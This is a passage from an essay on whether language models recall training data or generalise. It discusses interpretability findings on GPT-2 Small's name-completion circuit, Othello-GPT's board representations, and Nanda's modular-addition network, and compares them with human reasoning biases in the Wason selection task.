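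Grzankowski applies this to two networks. One is GPT-2 Small, a language model with about 117 million weights. When given a sentence about John and Mary going shopping that stops after "John gave a bottle of milk to", it adds "Mary". Researchers found that it identifies the names, discards any that occur twice, and outputs the remaining one. Grzankowski calls this a dumb process because it doesn't involve knowing that people seldom give things to themselves.

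But the process isn't recall either, since it should work for pairs of names that never occurred together in training. Looking inside the network can also help a tester choose altered questions that it might get wrong. For example, in "John and Mary went to the shops. John was thirsty, so Mary gave a bottle of milk to", both names occur twice, so the procedure as described would leave no name to output.

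His other example is Othello-GPT, which researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without showing it a board. They found that its internal states encoded the position of the pieces. When they altered the encoded position, the network's predictions changed to match. Grzankowski thinks that, if this interpretation holds up, the network shows a real spark of intelligence.

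Later findings make the example less impressive. Millière and Buckner report research suggesting that Othello-GPT relies on a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules, not one consistent method of tracking the board. Vafa and colleagues found that when networks trained on Othello reconstruct a board wrongly, the wrong board often allows exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks seem to track the information needed to predict moves, but not always the whole position.

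Inspecting a model's mechanism also cannot settle every question about its intelligence. Grzankowski admits he has no complete set of conditions for intelligence, so researchers may agree on exactly how GPT-2 Small chooses a name and still disagree about whether choosing it that way is intelligent.

### When to look inside

Millière and Buckner weigh behavioural and mechanistic evidence more evenly. They reject the idea that language models are literally like Block's machine, since the models produce text that was not in their training data. They take more seriously the suggestion that the models succeed mainly on tasks similar to their training examples and fail when a task is too different. To test this, they recommend controlled behavioural experiments and studies of what causes the behaviour inside the network.

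The word "causes" matters because a network may contain information that it doesn't use. A researcher might be able to tell from a network's internal activity whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, even if the network doesn't use that information to produce the verb. To test whether networks do use it, researchers erased it while changing as little else as they could. The networks then made more errors in matching verbs to subjects, so they had evidently been using it.

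Millière and Buckner add that the mechanisms researchers find in networks rarely match a neat procedure exactly. Modular addition is unusually tidy, yet Nanda and colleagues still needed a lot of manual work to analyse a tiny network trained only on this task. Researchers can currently check some of a large model's important responses this way, but not every answer in a long test.

Whether a tester needs to examine a system's internal mechanism depends on what else she knows. If she controlled everything the system learned from, and it started with no relevant content, success on varied unseen questions is strong evidence of generalisation. If she doesn't know what the system contained at the start, or if memorised answers could have interfered and caused a failure, internal evidence can settle what its answers leave unclear.

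### Mixtures of recall and generalisation

Asking whether a system recalls or generalises may be a mistake if most systems do both. Nanda's network did both for thousands of passes through its training data, and Claude 3.5 Haiku combined stored facts about digits with a calculation. People also mix the two. In the Wason selection task, people choose which cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. They do much better when the rule concerns underage drinking than when it concerns letters and numbers, although the logic is the same. Millière and Buckner cite a study in which language models showed the same kind of bias.

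This is a good objection to dividing systems into memorisers and thinkers. It is a weaker objection to the novelty definition, which applies to each response separately and so doesn't require a system to be wholly one or the other. A student may recite one exam answer and work out the next, and only the second counts as intelligent under this definition.

The harder cases are single responses that involve both recall and generalisation. A chess player may recognise half of a position and calculate the rest. One way to judge such a response is to ask what would remain of it without the stored answer. Nanda and colleagues did something close to this. When they removed the five components of the general procedure early in training, the network still did well on its training pairs, so it must have relied on memorised answers. Removing them later in training did much more harm. The size of the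 effect shows how far the network depended on each method at that point.

By this standard, the table adder has nothing left without its stored sums. The carrying adder also needs its stored sums of single digits, but it still has to work out 347 + 285. The distinction therefore depends on whether the system stored an answer to this particular question, not whether it stored anything at all. Nobody can remove one memory from a person and repeat the test, so psychologists still have to rely on questions they have good reason to think the person hasn't met.
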